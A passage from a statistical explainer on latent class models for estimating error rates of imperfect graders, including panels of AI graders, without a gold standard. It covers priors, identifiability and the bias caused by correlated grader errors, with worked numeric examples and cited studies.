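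The verdicts do contain some information about the false alarm rates. A's rate cannot be above 0.059 and B's cannot be above 0.118, because a higher rate would require the other grader's sensitivity to exceed 1. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes the general possibility that infinite data rule out some plausible values but leave others.

Suppose two evaluators both have unlimited verdicts from A and B, and each has also seen the graders assess 50 sound items in an earlier project. At their true error rates, A would raise 2.5 false alarms on average and B would raise 5. The first evaluator happened to see slightly fewer and the second slightly more. Each updates a flat prior on specificity with these results, and uses flat priors for the sensitivities and the prevalence. The last two rows of the table follow from Gustafson's result.

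| | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms by A in 50 sound items | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms by B in 50 sound items | 3 | 7 |
| Prior for A's specificity | beta(50, 2) | beta(47, 5) |
| Prior for B's specificity | beta(48, 4) | beta(44, 8) |
| Estimated prevalence (median) | 15% | 10% |
| 95% credible interval | 9–23% | 8–16% |

Both priors are reasonable, and both intervals contain the true prevalence of 10 percent. But one evaluator would report 50 percent more failures than the other, and grading another million items would not bring their estimates closer. Flat priors on every parameter would not be neutral either, and would give a median of 15 percent with an interval of 8 to 26 percent.

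Gustafson also found that sample size had little effect on the posteriors in real data on 307 heart patients who had two imperfect tests. His model was unidentifiable because it allowed the tests' errors to be correlated. Dividing all the counts by four barely widened the posteriors, whereas it would roughly double their width in an identifiable model. He also simulated several hundred sets of true values and calculated the intervals that this kind of model would give for each set with unlimited data. The intervals were on average 37 percentage points wide for the prevalence and 16 to 17 points wide for the sensitivities and specificities. At least 93 percent of the intervals for each quantity contained the true value. An unidentifiable model can therefore still be informative if its priors are reasonable.

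Even an identifiable model can depend heavily on its priors. In *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, Gustafson (2005) found that the prior in the Hui–Walter model can still have considerable influence in large samples if the two populations' prevalences are close.

Comparing each posterior with its prior is one way to check for the problem. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (Cademartori, 2023) uses their closeness to measure how poorly the data identify a quantity. This check would have flagged the specificity of serology in the *Strongyloides* study. But a posterior that differs greatly from its own prior can still depend on other priors. The prevalence in that study had a flat prior and a much narrower posterior, largely because of the experts' beliefs about the tests.

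### Sharing information across many graders

Priors have a different use when there are many graders but each has given few verdicts. The model may be identifiable, but its estimates for individual graders are unreliable. A hierarchical prior treats the graders as members of a population and estimates the population's average accuracy and spread from all the verdicts together. The model then pulls each grader's estimate toward the average, most strongly for graders with the fewest verdicts, a process called partial pooling.

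For example, suppose the graders' sensitivities follow a beta(16, 4) distribution, with a mean of 0.80. A grader who flags one of three failures has a raw sensitivity of 0.33, but a pooled estimate of (16 + 1) / (20 + 3) = 0.74. A grader who flags 100 of 300 failures has the same raw sensitivity and a pooled estimate of 0.36.

*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) tested six models on four sets of crowdsourced labels. The models included a fully pooled model, in which all annotators have the same error rates, the Dawid–Skene model with separate error rates for each annotator and fixed priors, and a hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene. The table shows the share of items that each method labelled correctly.

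| Data set | Items | Annotators | Majority vote | Fully pooled | Dawid–Skene | Hierarchical Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 177 | 34 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Order of events | 462 | 76 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Textual entailment | 800 | 164 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Phrase Detectives | 5,892 | 294 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

On the two smallest sets, the choice of model did not change the inferred labels, but it did affect predictions of held-out labels. On the word-sense data, ordinary Dawid–Skene predicted held-out labels worse than the fully pooled model because it had fitted separate error rates to too little data. The hierarchical version predicted them better than either.

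Phrase Detectives is an online game in which players label how phrases in a text refer to one another. On its data, the hierarchical model did much worse than ordinary Dawid–Skene, even though half of the players labelled 13 items or fewer and pooling might be expected to help most when players label so little. Paun and colleagues explain that a few very good players produced most of the labels and many much weaker players produced the rest. The hierarchical prior assumed a single population with one average, which described neither group well, so they suggest a prior with more than one peak. A panel that mixes strong and weak AI models could cause the same problem.

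### AI panels with small evaluation sets

Panels of AI graders usually have few members, and the evaluation sets can also be small. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) addresses the case where several AI graders rate a few hundred items or fewer on a scale such as 1 to 5. With five possible ratings, the Dawid–Skene model has a confusion matrix of 25 cells for each grader. In one set of news summaries, 25 percent of these cells had fewer than five observations when the graders rated all 1,600 summaries, and 86 percent did when they rated only 50.

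AGORA places each item on a continuous scale of quality instead of in a class. It describes each grader with four thresholds that separate the ratings and a discrimination, which measures how sharply the grader's ratings respond to quality. Graders with higher discrimination have more influence on the result. The discriminations have a horseshoe prior, which pulls those of uninformative graders strongly toward zero but leaves large ones almost unchanged.

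Ahn compared the methods on a panel of five AI graders. The scores below are Spearman correlations with human ratings, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. "All" means the complete data set, and "50" is the average over random sets of 50 items.

| Method | Summaries, all 1,600 | Summaries, 50 | Dialogue, all 360 | Dialogue, 50 | Translation, all 19,725 | Translation, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
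| Mean rating | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.672 | 0.668 | 0.416 | 0.402 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 | 0.695 | 0.678 | 0.423 | 0.399 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.426 | 0.409 |

At 50 items, Dawid–Skene loses most of its advantage over the plain mean, while AGORA keeps more of its advantage. The prior is not the main reason. On the complete sets, removing it lowered the correlation by only 0.003 for summaries and 0.008 for dialogue. The prior helped somewhat more after Ahn added two adversarial graders who mirrored other graders' ratings. For summaries, the correlation was then 0.535 with the prior and 0.527 without it. For dialogue, it was 0.680 with the prior and 0.663 without it.

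AGORA also uses the order of the ratings, whereas the Dawid–Skene program in the comparison treated 4 and 5 as no more alike than 1 and 5. Ahn did not test a hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene, so the results do not show whether pooling would have closed the gap.

AGORA's gain over simple averaging depends on the panel. Across 30 randomly chosen panels rating 50 items, AGORA's average correlation was 0.518 for summaries, 0.718 for dialogue and 0.442 for translation, compared with 0.510, 0.715 and 0.442 for the mean rating. The gain was much larger when Ahn added up to eight graders that gave random ratings. For summaries, AGORA's correlation then stayed between 0.543 and 0.562, while the mean rating's correlation fell from 0.536 to 0.436. These tests measure how well each method ranks items, so they do not show whether it could estimate how many items fail. AGORA also assumes that graders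 err independently given an item's quality.

### What authors should report

The priors and assumptions can determine the answer, so readers need to know them. STARD-BLCM is a 2017 reporting guideline for studies that estimate test accuracy with Bayesian latent class models. It adapts STARD, the standard guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. The EQUATOR Network's *STARD-BLCM* page provides a checklist. *Reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent class models* (Kostoulas, Nielsen and colleagues, 2017) describes three main additions to STARD.

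Authors should first define the latent condition, because without a gold standard its meaning depends on what the tests detect. In the *Strongyloides* study, a stool examination detects a parasite present now, while antibodies can remain after a cure. A recovered refugee who still has antibodies would be a false positive on the antibody test if the condition is current infection, but a true positive if it is infection at any time. Evaluators of AI systems face the same choice if some graders check whether a reply is false and others check whether it is misleading.

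Authors should also describe the model and its assumptions in detail, including whether the tests err independently. Kostoulas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 28 percent of studies using latent class models reported no evidence of checks on the model's assumptions or fit.

The third addition is to report and justify the priors used in the main analysis and in sensitivity analyses that repeat the estimation with different priors. Kostoulas and colleagues consider this especially important for models that are not identifiable. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) makes its priors understandable to readers by explaining, for example, that a beta(10, 1) prior for one test's specificity gives a 95 percent probability that the specificity is above 74 percent. The paper also constrains each test's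 sensitivity to exceed its false positive rate, which rules out the mirror-image solution.

In a simple sensitivity analysis in 1995, Joseph and colleagues found that widening every prior range for the tests by 10 percentage points changed the interval for the prevalence of *Strongyloides* from 52–91 percent to 41–91 percent. Narrowing the ranges by the same amount changed it to 58–94 percent. The wider ranges lowered the bottom of the interval partly because specificity cannot exceed 100 percent. Its range could only widen downward, so the model counted more of the positive results as false.

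## How correlated mistakes bias the estimates

Graders often make the same mistake for the same reason. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) gives the example of clinicians who sort patients into two groups when the underlying condition is a matter of degree. Several clinicians are likely to misclassify patients near the dividing line in the same way, especially if they had similar training. Vacek (1985) was concerned about tests that rely on the same physiological process. Vacek's example, quoted in *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* (Kadane, 2026), is two tests based on the same antibody reaction, where whatever inhibits the reaction in one test may also inhibit it in the other. Keddie and colleagues note that false positives can coincide too, because other parasites in an uninfected person's body may raise the chance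 of a false positive on several tests at once.

A model that assumes conditional independence attributes all agreement beyond chance to the items' true status, so it treats shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. In the extreme case, all the graders are copies of the same AI grader and give identical verdicts. Three copies of the invented grader C would flag the same 11.5 percent of items. The model would estimate a prevalence of 11.5 percent and perfect accuracy for all three graders, although each misses 30 percent of failures.

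### Two AI graders that err together

Suppose that the AI graders B and C keep their individual error rates but tend to err on the same items. B misses 10 percent of failures and C misses 30 percent, so if they erred independently, 3 percent of failures would be missed by both. Suppose instead that 8 percent are missed by both, and that 3.5 percent of sound items are flagged by both, rather than the 0.5 percent expected under independence. The differences, 0.05 and 0.03, are the covariances of their errors among failures and among sound items, and correspond to correlations of 0.36 and 0.46. A, the human, still errs independently of both.

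The shared mistakes raise the covariance between B and C over all items from 0.0468 to

0.0468 + 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.0788.

A's covariances with B and C stay at 0.0540 and 0.0439. The third moment changes as well, because A's verdict is on average 0.675 above its flag rate for failures and 0.075 below it for sound items:

T = 0.02808 + 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.675 − 0.90 × 0.03 × 0.075 = 0.02943.

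An evaluator who wrongly assumes independence would put these numbers into the formulas for three graders:

1. The ratio r is 0.02943² / (0.0540 × 0.0439 × 0.0788) = 4.64, so v = 1 / 8.64 = 0.1158.
2. The prevalence is 0.5 − √(0.25 − 0.1158) = 0.134, when it is really 0.10.
3. A's Youden index is √[0.0540 × 0.0439 / (0.1158 × 0.0788)] = 0.51, when it is really 0.75.
4. Dividing A's covariances with B and C by v and by A's Youden index gives 0.92 for B and 0.74 for C. The true values are 0.80 and 0.65.

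A is actually the second-best grader, but it now appears to be the worst by a wide margin. Its sensitivity is 0.80, but the estimate is 0.125 + 0.866 × 0.51 = 0.57. This happens because the third step estimates A's accuracy from how strongly its verdicts are associated with those of B and C, relative to how strongly B and C are associated with each other. When B and C agree more, the same association with A produces a lower estimate of A's accuracy.

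The model reproduces all eight pattern frequencies exactly and every estimate is a possible value, so the evaluator has no sign that anything is wrong.

Pepe and Janes suggest tracing this kind of bias through the posteriors. The EM algorithm averages over the items' posteriors, so its estimates would be correct if the posteriors were. In the example, most of the bias comes from the 4.4 percent of items that B and C flag and A passes. Only 31 percent of these items are failures, and the rest are false alarms that B and C share. The model gives each of these items a posterior probability of failure of 0.98, because two independent graders with the accuracy it estimates for B and C would rarely raise the same false alarm. It therefore counts nearly all of these items as failures that A missed.

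A also loses credit for failures that it alone detects. Of the items that only A flags, 14 percent are failures. The model estimates that 1 percent are, so it counts almost all of A's correct flags on these items as false alarms.

### Shared misses and shared false alarms

Shared misses and shared false alarms affect the estimates differently. The table shows what the model would estimate with unlimited data if B and C shared only misses (a covariance of 0.05 among failures), only false alarms (a covariance of 0.03 among sound items), or both.

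| Quantity | True value | Shared misses only | Shared false alarms only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.149 | 0.134 |
| Sensitivity of A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Sensitivity of B | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity of C | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Specificity of A | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Specificity of B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Specificity of C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

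If B and C share misses but not false alarms, the model in effect moves some failures into the sound class. The failures can be divided mathematically into two groups within which B and C err independently. In the larger group, both graders are more accurate than they are on failures overall. In the smaller group, which contains 9 percent of the failures, they flag items only as often as they flag sound ones. Because the model assumes independence within each class, it puts the smaller group with the sound items. This raises the estimated sensitivities of B and C and lowers the estimated prevalence of failures. It also lowers A's estimated specificity, because A's correct flags on the misplaced failures count as false alarms.

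Shared false alarms instead raise the estimated prevalence. The model moves 5.5 percent of the sound items into the failure class. This is a smaller share, but the sound class is nine times as large as the failure class, so they add almost 5 percentage points to the estimate. Grader A correctly passed nearly all of these items, but the model counts those verdicts as misses.

Vacek analysed Hui and Walter's design, which uses two graders and two populations. According to Torrance's summary, dependence can make the estimated error rates too low and the estimated prevalence too high or too low. The table shows the same pattern because the two designs are mathematically alike. A's verdict divides the items into those it flagged and those it passed, and these groups differ in prevalence just as Hui and Walter's two populations do. If B and C shared mistakes in this way in two real populations,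 the Hui–Walter method would overestimate their accuracy by exactly the amounts in the table.

An evaluator who measures one grader against another has a different problem, because the reference grader also makes mistakes. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* (2012) accepts that shared errors increase a test's agreement with an imperfect reference, but questions the view that they make the test look better than it is. In the invented example, C has a true sensitivity of 0.70. Measured against B, its apparent sensitivity is 0.38 if the two err independently and 0.55 if they share both kinds of mistake, so C's sensitivity is underestimated in both cases.

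### Rare failures make the bias worse

In the next table, only the true prevalence varies, and both kinds of shared mistake are still present. The estimates for the prevalence and for A change a lot, but those for B and C stay the same because they depend only on how the two graders behave within each class.

| True prevalence | Estimated prevalence | Estimated sensitivity of A (true value 0.80) | Estimated specificity of A (true value 0.95) |
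|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.3% | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 13.4% | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 5.5% | 0.18 | 0.95 |

When 1 percent of items are failures, the model estimates more than five times the true number of failures and a miss rate of 82 percent for the human. This happens because the model attributes the covariance between B and C to their accuracy, although some of it comes from shared mistakes. At a prevalence of 50 percent, their response to the true status contributes 0.130 to the covariance and their shared mistakes contribute 0.040. At 1 percent, the contributions are 0.005 and 0.030, so shared mistakes account for most of the covariance.

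Torrance studied the same question by simulating three or four graders in one population, with pairs of graders that tended to make the same errors. The model usually overestimated prevalence when the true value was below 50 percent. It also underestimated the error rates of the dependent graders and overestimated those of any independent ones. She considered the method most dangerous when prevalence is low and the false positive rate is high, as is common in screening. A high false positive rate leaves more room for shared false alarms. If two graders each flag only 1 percent of sound items, the covariance of their errors on those items cannot exceed 0.01.

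Torrance-Rynard and Walter (1997) found that the independence model often gives estimates with relatively small bias, though the bias may be more serious when prevalence and specificity are both low. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) examined dependence that arises because another patient characteristic affects both tests. It found that the bias from ignoring this dependence is generally small, even when the characteristic has a moderate effect. But bias that is small on average across many scenarios can still be large for an evaluator looking for rare failures. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* reports a low-prevalence simulation with two highly dependent tests in which the independence model estimated one test's sensitivity at 13 percent, a figure the paper calls unrealistic.

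A rule of thumb based on correlation has the same limitation, because whether a correlation is small enough to ignore depends on how common failures are. Kadane cites earlier work on Bayesian estimates from two tests, in which correlation had minimal effect below 0.20 and a substantial effect above 0.4. Suppose the errors of B and C have a correlation of exactly 0.20 in both classes. At a true prevalence of 10 percent, the three-grader model would estimate a prevalence of 11.5 percent and a sensitivity of 0.67 for A. At a true prevalence of 1 percent, it would estimate a prevalence of 3.2 percent and a sensitivity of 0.28.

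### Simulations with four and five tests

Keddie and colleagues simulated studies in which 500 people, half of them infected, each had five tests. One test resembled a bacterial culture and erred independently of the others, and the other four resembled serological tests. Each test had a median sensitivity of 0.65, and the median specificity was 0.99 for culture and 0.90 for the serological tests.

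The researchers made the four serological tests dependent by giving each person a random value that raised or lowered the chance of a correct result on all of them. Sensitivity then ranged from 48 to 78 percent across the middle half of infected people. They generated 1,000 data sets for each scenario and recorded how often the model's 95 percent credible intervals contained the true values. The table gives these percentages for the model that assumes independence.

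| Where the serological tests' errors were dependent | Culture sensitivity | Culture specificity | Serology sensitivity | Serology specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 96.4% | 99.8% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| Among infected people | 94.7% | 8.3% | 80.4% | 95.4% |
| Among uninfected people | 81.0% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 97.5% |
| In both groups | 92.2% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 94.7% |

The lowest coverage, 8.3 percent, was for culture, the only test that did not share the others' errors. As with the invented graders, this can happen because the model counts many infected people as uninfected when several serological tests miss them, and so counts their correct positive cultures as false positives. When the dependence was among uninfected people instead, coverage fell for culture's sensitivity. Coverage was better for the serological tests, although their sensitivities fell outside the interval about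 a fifth of the time in the second scenario.

Keddie and colleagues found the largest bias when the dependence was among infected people. They attribute this to the tests having only moderate sensitivity but fairly high specificity. The 50 percent prevalence also matters. In the invented example, where only a tenth of items are failures, shared false alarms do much more harm than shared misses.

They also reanalysed real data on 320 patients with fever in northeast Thailand, tested for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. The estimated specificities of the four serological tests were 87, 65, 76 and 97 percent when errors were assumed independent, and 76, 55, 65 and 95 percent after allowing for shared errors in both classes. The estimated sensitivity of culture rose from 61 to 67 percent. Nobody knows the true values, but the second model predicted the observed combinations of results better.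 The estimates also changed in the expected directions, since assuming independence had made the similar serological tests look more specific and culture look less sensitive.

A larger sample does not help if the independence assumption is wrong. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which shared misses. They varied the prevalence, the tests' accuracy, the strength of the dependence and the sample size across 504 scenarios, with 1,000 data sets each. The independence model overestimated the sensitivities of the dependent pair by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and 95 percent of the biases were between −0.3 and 39.7 points. Its 95 percent credible intervals contained the true sensitivities only about 18 percent of the time. With 5,000 people, this fell to about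 5 percent, because larger samples narrow the interval around the wrong value. The model also underestimated the prevalence, as the invented example suggests it would when a pair shares only misses.

Four tests give more frequencies than the model needs to estimate its parameters, so its fit can be checked, but the usual checks performed poorly. The best of them detected a problem in 74 percent of data sets. One common check, which compares the observed correlation between each pair of tests with the correlation the model predicts, flagged the dependent pair in 12 percent of data sets and the other pair, whose errors were independent, in 65 percent.

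One scenario shows why the check flagged the wrong pair. All four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and half of the people had the disease. Shared misses raised the first pair's rate of agreement from 82 to 87 percent. The fitted model accounted for this by raising its accuracy estimates for both tests, and predicted 86 percent. This adjustment worsened its prediction for the second pair, which was 79 percent when the actual rate was 82 percent. The misfit therefore appeared mainly in the second pair, whose errors were independent. In some scenarios where the independent pair was much more accurate than the dependent pair, the model fitted the independent pair instead. Its estimates were then unbiased or nearly so, and the check correctly identified the dependent pair.

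### A blind spot that every grader shares

So far, at least one grader has erred independently of the rest. Suppose instead that 10 percent of items are failures, including 4 percent of all items that look acceptable to every grader. These hidden failures might be fluent replies containing a false claim that no grader recognizes as false. Each grader flags them at the same rate as sound items, and the graders otherwise err independently.

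The verdicts then have exactly the distribution that independent graders would produce at a prevalence of 6 percent. The model reports that prevalence, and the sensitivities it reports apply only to the visible failures. A grader with an apparent sensitivity of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 has a true sensitivity of

(0.06 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.05) / 0.10 = 0.56.

If the three invented graders had this blind spot and the model estimated their sensitivities at the usual 0.80, 0.90 and 0.70, their true sensitivities would be 0.50, 0.58 and 0.44. The estimated specificities would still be correct.

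Adding more graders with the same blind spot doesn't reveal it. Each added grader would supply more frequencies to check the model against, but the model would predict all of them correctly. The larger panel would only push the posterior probability of failure toward zero for nearly every hidden failure.

Adding one grader that can see the hidden failures doesn't reveal them either. Suppose a human joins the panel, catches 80 percent of failures of both kinds and flags 5 percent of sound items. The model still fits perfectly with a prevalence of 6 percent. It counts the human's correct flags on hidden failures as false alarms, and estimates the human's false alarm rate at

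(0.04 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) / 0.94 = 0.082.

The evaluator would conclude that the human is too strict. If the evaluator added a second human of the same kind, who errs independently of the first, the model would finally fail to match the data. Of the items the model classifies as sound, 3.0 percent would be flagged by both humans, but their apparent false alarm rates predict only 0.7 percent.

Torrance's simulations left out dependence among three graders, which she thought unlikely in practice if the graders work separately and do not communicate. But a shared blind spot produces this kind of dependence without communication, because a single property of the item affects every grader.

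### What the latent class represents

The hearing-test data that Pepe and Janes analysed show how much the model's classes can differ from the condition of interest. The table groups the observations by how many of the three tests were positive.

| Positive tests | Observations | Model's average probability of impairment | Actual share with impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 162 | 1% | 23% |
| 1 | 145 | 16% | 30% |
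| 2 | 152 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 207 | 99% | 63% |

The model gave posterior probabilities close to 0 or 1 for the cases on which the tests agreed, but it often misclassified them. Based on these posteriors, one would diagnose impairment when at least two tests are positive. Pepe and Janes calculated that this rule would misclassify 42 percent of unimpaired cases and miss 30 percent of impaired ones.

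They also restate an earlier objection from Pepe and others. Latent class analysis never defines the disease clinically, so its estimates of how accurately a test detects that disease are not well defined either. The model fits two classes within which the verdicts are independent, and the analyst then names one of them after the disease. In the blind-spot example, the model's class consists of failures that the graders can recognise. Sensitivity is 0.90 for that class and 0.56 for failures in general, and the evaluator cannot tell from the verdicts which of the two has been measured.

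In their 2005 working paper, Pepe and Janes concluded that one cannot endorse the results of latent class analysis as scientific, because the latent structure is unknowable. The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), is milder and asks analysts to justify their assumptions about dependence in both diseased and nondiseased subjects, using both a clear clinical definition of the disease and biological knowledge of what causes each test result.

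Some users of the models accept that requirement. Kadane writes that how seriously to take the estimates depends on how satisfied one is with their assumptions. His analysis of four chlamydia tests allows for dependence between two that detect the bacterium's DNA. Following STARD-BLCM by defining the latent condition as what the tests detect makes the estimates easier to interpret, but it doesn't help graders detect failures that they all miss.

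Other defenders compare latent class models with alternatives such as the composite reference standard, a fixed rule that combines several imperfect tests into a single diagnosis. Dendukuri (2018), in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, prefers latent class analysis because it estimates each patient's probability of disease instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, and because it can adjust for each test's errors and for dependence between tests. The hearing data weaken the first reason when the model wrongly assumes independence, because a probability of 99 percent is worse than a plain "yes" if only 63 percent of such cases have the condition.

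Keddie and colleagues also simulated treating one imperfect test as a gold standard. This underestimated the specificity of the serological tests by 10 to 20 percentage points, and none of the credible intervals for that specificity contained the true value. They conclude that assuming that the tests' errors are independent is much better, even when the assumption is false.

Their conclusion holds only partly for the invented graders when B and C share both kinds of mistake. Treating A as the gold standard gives B a sensitivity of 0.61, much further from the true 0.90 than the model's 0.97. But A's flag rate of 12.5 percent is closer to the true prevalence than the model's estimate of 13.4 percent. If the true prevalence were 1 percent, both would overestimate it by about the same amount, with A flagging 5.75 percent of items and the model estimating 5.5 percent.

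## Models that allow correlated errors

A latent class model can allow for shared mistakes by including terms for how graders' errors are correlated among items with the same true status. Agreement beyond chance can then reflect shared mistakes as well as accuracy. But each term adds an unknown, so the evaluator needs more graders, outside information or a strong assumption about why the errors coincide.

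### Terms for pairs of graders

The most direct approach adds a covariance for each pair of graders and each class. Dendukuri and Joseph developed a Bayesian version in 2001. For graders j and k, the probability that both flag a failure becomes

P(both flag | failure) = SeⱼSeₖ + cov.

The probability that both miss it rises by the same amount, and the probabilities that only j or only k flags it each fall by that amount, so each grader's sensitivity stays the same. A separate covariance adjusts the probabilities for sound items in the same way.

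The covariance has an upper limit, because two graders cannot both flag more failures than either of them flags alone:

cov ≤ min(Seⱼ, Seₖ) − SeⱼSeₖ.

For the invented AI graders B and C, the limit among failures is 0.70 − 0.63 = 0.07. At that limit, C misses every failure B misses, but the correlation between their errors is only 0.51 because C also misses many others. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* that simple formulas for the limits rarely exist when more than two tests are dependent. Software can discard draws that imply impossible probabilities, but this may substantially change the analyst's intended priors.

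Each pair of graders with dependent errors adds two unknowns to the model. With one such pair, three graders give nine unknowns and only seven free frequencies, while four graders give 11 unknowns and 15 free frequencies. Analysts therefore usually allow dependence in only a few pairs. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records*, for example, compares four algorithms for finding pneumonia cases and allows the one based on diagnostic codes to depend on two of the others.

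*An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* proposes a method for including every dependence term without priors. The method holds the dependence terms fixed while EM estimates the tests' accuracy, then assigns each pattern of results to its more probable class and recalculates the dependence terms. In *An intercomparison study of ELISAs*, Schoneberg, Böttcher and colleagues (2022) applied it to six antibody tests on 804 pigs. Allowing for dependence among every combination of two to six tests takes 57 terms per class, so the model has 127 unknowns to estimate from 63 frequencies.

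Six runs of the algorithm, each from a different set of starting values, gave an estimated prevalence between 75.3 and 76.8 percent and a specificity between 77 and 80 percent for the least specific test. In a vaccinated subgroup, the estimates depended more on the starting values. But alternating between two groups of unknowns does not add information, so even the close agreement in the full data set cannot mean that the verdicts determined the answer. The six runs also used the same starting prevalence.

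Log-linear models describe the same dependence on a different scale. Within each class, every pattern of verdicts has a weight μ, where yⱼ is 1 if grader j flags the item and 0 if not:

log μ = Σⱼ λⱼyⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ λⱼₖyⱼyₖ.

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the pattern's probability. The interaction λⱼₖ is the logarithm of an odds ratio that measures how strongly the two graders' verdicts are associated. In the earlier example where B and C share misses, 68 percent of failures are flagged by both graders, 22 percent by B alone, 2 percent by C alone and 8 percent by neither. The odds ratio is (0.68 × 0.08) / (0.22 × 0.02) = 12.4, so λ is 2.5.

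A log-linear model has as many unknowns as the corresponding covariance model, but any value of λ gives valid probabilities, so there are no limits to enforce. However, λⱼ no longer translates directly into a sensitivity. B's value of λⱼ describes only the failures that C passes, of which B flags 73 percent. Getting B's sensitivity of 0.90 requires adding up the probabilities of all the patterns in which B flags the item.

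### Items that are hard for every grader

Pairwise terms don't explain why graders make errors on the same items. Other models assume that some items are harder than others, which makes errors correlated across all the graders.

Qu, Tan and Kutner proposed a random-effects model in 1996. Each item has a hidden value b, drawn from a standard normal distribution, that raises or lowers every grader's chance of flagging it. For a failure,

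P(grader j flags the item | b) = Φ(βⱼ + σb),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The parameter σ measures how much failures vary in difficulty, and sound items have their own β's and σ. Averaging over b gives the grader's sensitivity, Φ(βⱼ / √(1 + σ²)).

Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, simulated six tests with β = 2.31 and σ = 1.5, which gives each a sensitivity of 0.90. Each test detects 99 percent of cases of average difficulty, but only about 25 percent of cases two standard deviations harder.

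This version adds only two unknowns, but it assumes that difficulty affects every grader equally. A more flexible version gives each grader its own σ. Even then, one random effect cannot describe a panel where two AI graders share one kind of mistake and two humans share an unrelated kind.

GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009 for crowdsourced labels, models difficulty item by item. Each grader has an ability α and each item an easiness β, which is always positive, and

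P(correct verdict) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)).

In GLAD, a grader with an ability of 2 is right 88 percent of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 55 percent of the time on an item with an easiness of 0.1. The model has one ability per grader and one easiness per item, so it relies on priors to keep the estimates stable. Its main limitation is that difficulty can only reduce a competent grader to guessing, so it cannot represent a persuasive false answer that misleads most of the panel. Like the one-coin model, it does not distinguish sensitivity from specificity.

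Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, compared models with different dependence structures. One alternative to the random-effects model is their finite mixture model, which assumes that a share η of failures is so obvious that every grader flags them. Graders err independently on the remaining failures, where grader j has a sensitivity of wⱼ. Its overall sensitivity is

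Seⱼ = η + (1 − η)wⱼ.

Sound items likewise include a share that every grader passes. If half of the failures are obvious and a grader detects 80 percent of the others, its sensitivity is 0.90, the same as in the random-effects example. But the share of failures that all six graders on a panel miss is 1.4 percent in the random-effects example and only 0.003 percent in the finite mixture example.

The table lists the number of unknowns in each model for one population and R graders. The last column gives the smallest number of graders that provides at least as many free frequencies as unknowns. This condition is necessary for a unique answer but does not guarantee one.

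| Model | Unknowns | Fewest graders |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 2R + 1 | 3 |
| One dependent pair, covariance or log-linear | 2R + 3 | 4 |
| All pairs dependent, covariance or log-linear | R² + R + 1 | 5 |
| Random effect, equally strong for all graders | 2R + 3 | 4 |
| Random effect, separate strength for each grader | 4R + 1 | 5 |
| Finite mixture | 2R + 3 | 4 |

Models for repeated verdicts from one grader, such as the beta-binomial model, also let accuracy vary between items.

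### Separating quality from shared biases

AI graders may favour long answers whatever their quality. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, model each AI grader's score as depending on the answer's true quality and on confounders, which are other properties, such as length or style, that affect several graders' scores. Their method, Confounder-Aware Aggregation for Reliable Evaluation, estimates quality without known labels. For scores on a continuous scale, it has three steps:

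1. Calculate the covariance matrix of the graders' scores and invert it to get the precision matrix, Θ. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an entry of Θ is zero when two graders' scores are unrelated once all the other graders' scores are known.
2. Split Θ into S − L. The matrix S is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero, and the others represent direct links between particular graders. The matrix L has low rank, meaning that a few hidden factors can account for all of it.
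3. Extract the factors from L with a singular value decomposition, choose one of them as quality, and weight each grader's score by how strongly it is related to that factor.

The second step finds the S and L that minimise

½‖Θ − (S − L)‖² + γ(‖S‖₁ + τ‖L‖\*).

The first term measures how badly S − L reproduces Θ. ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S, so it penalises direct links. ‖L‖\* is the sum of the singular values of L, so it penalises additional factors. The constants γ and τ set the strength of the penalties.

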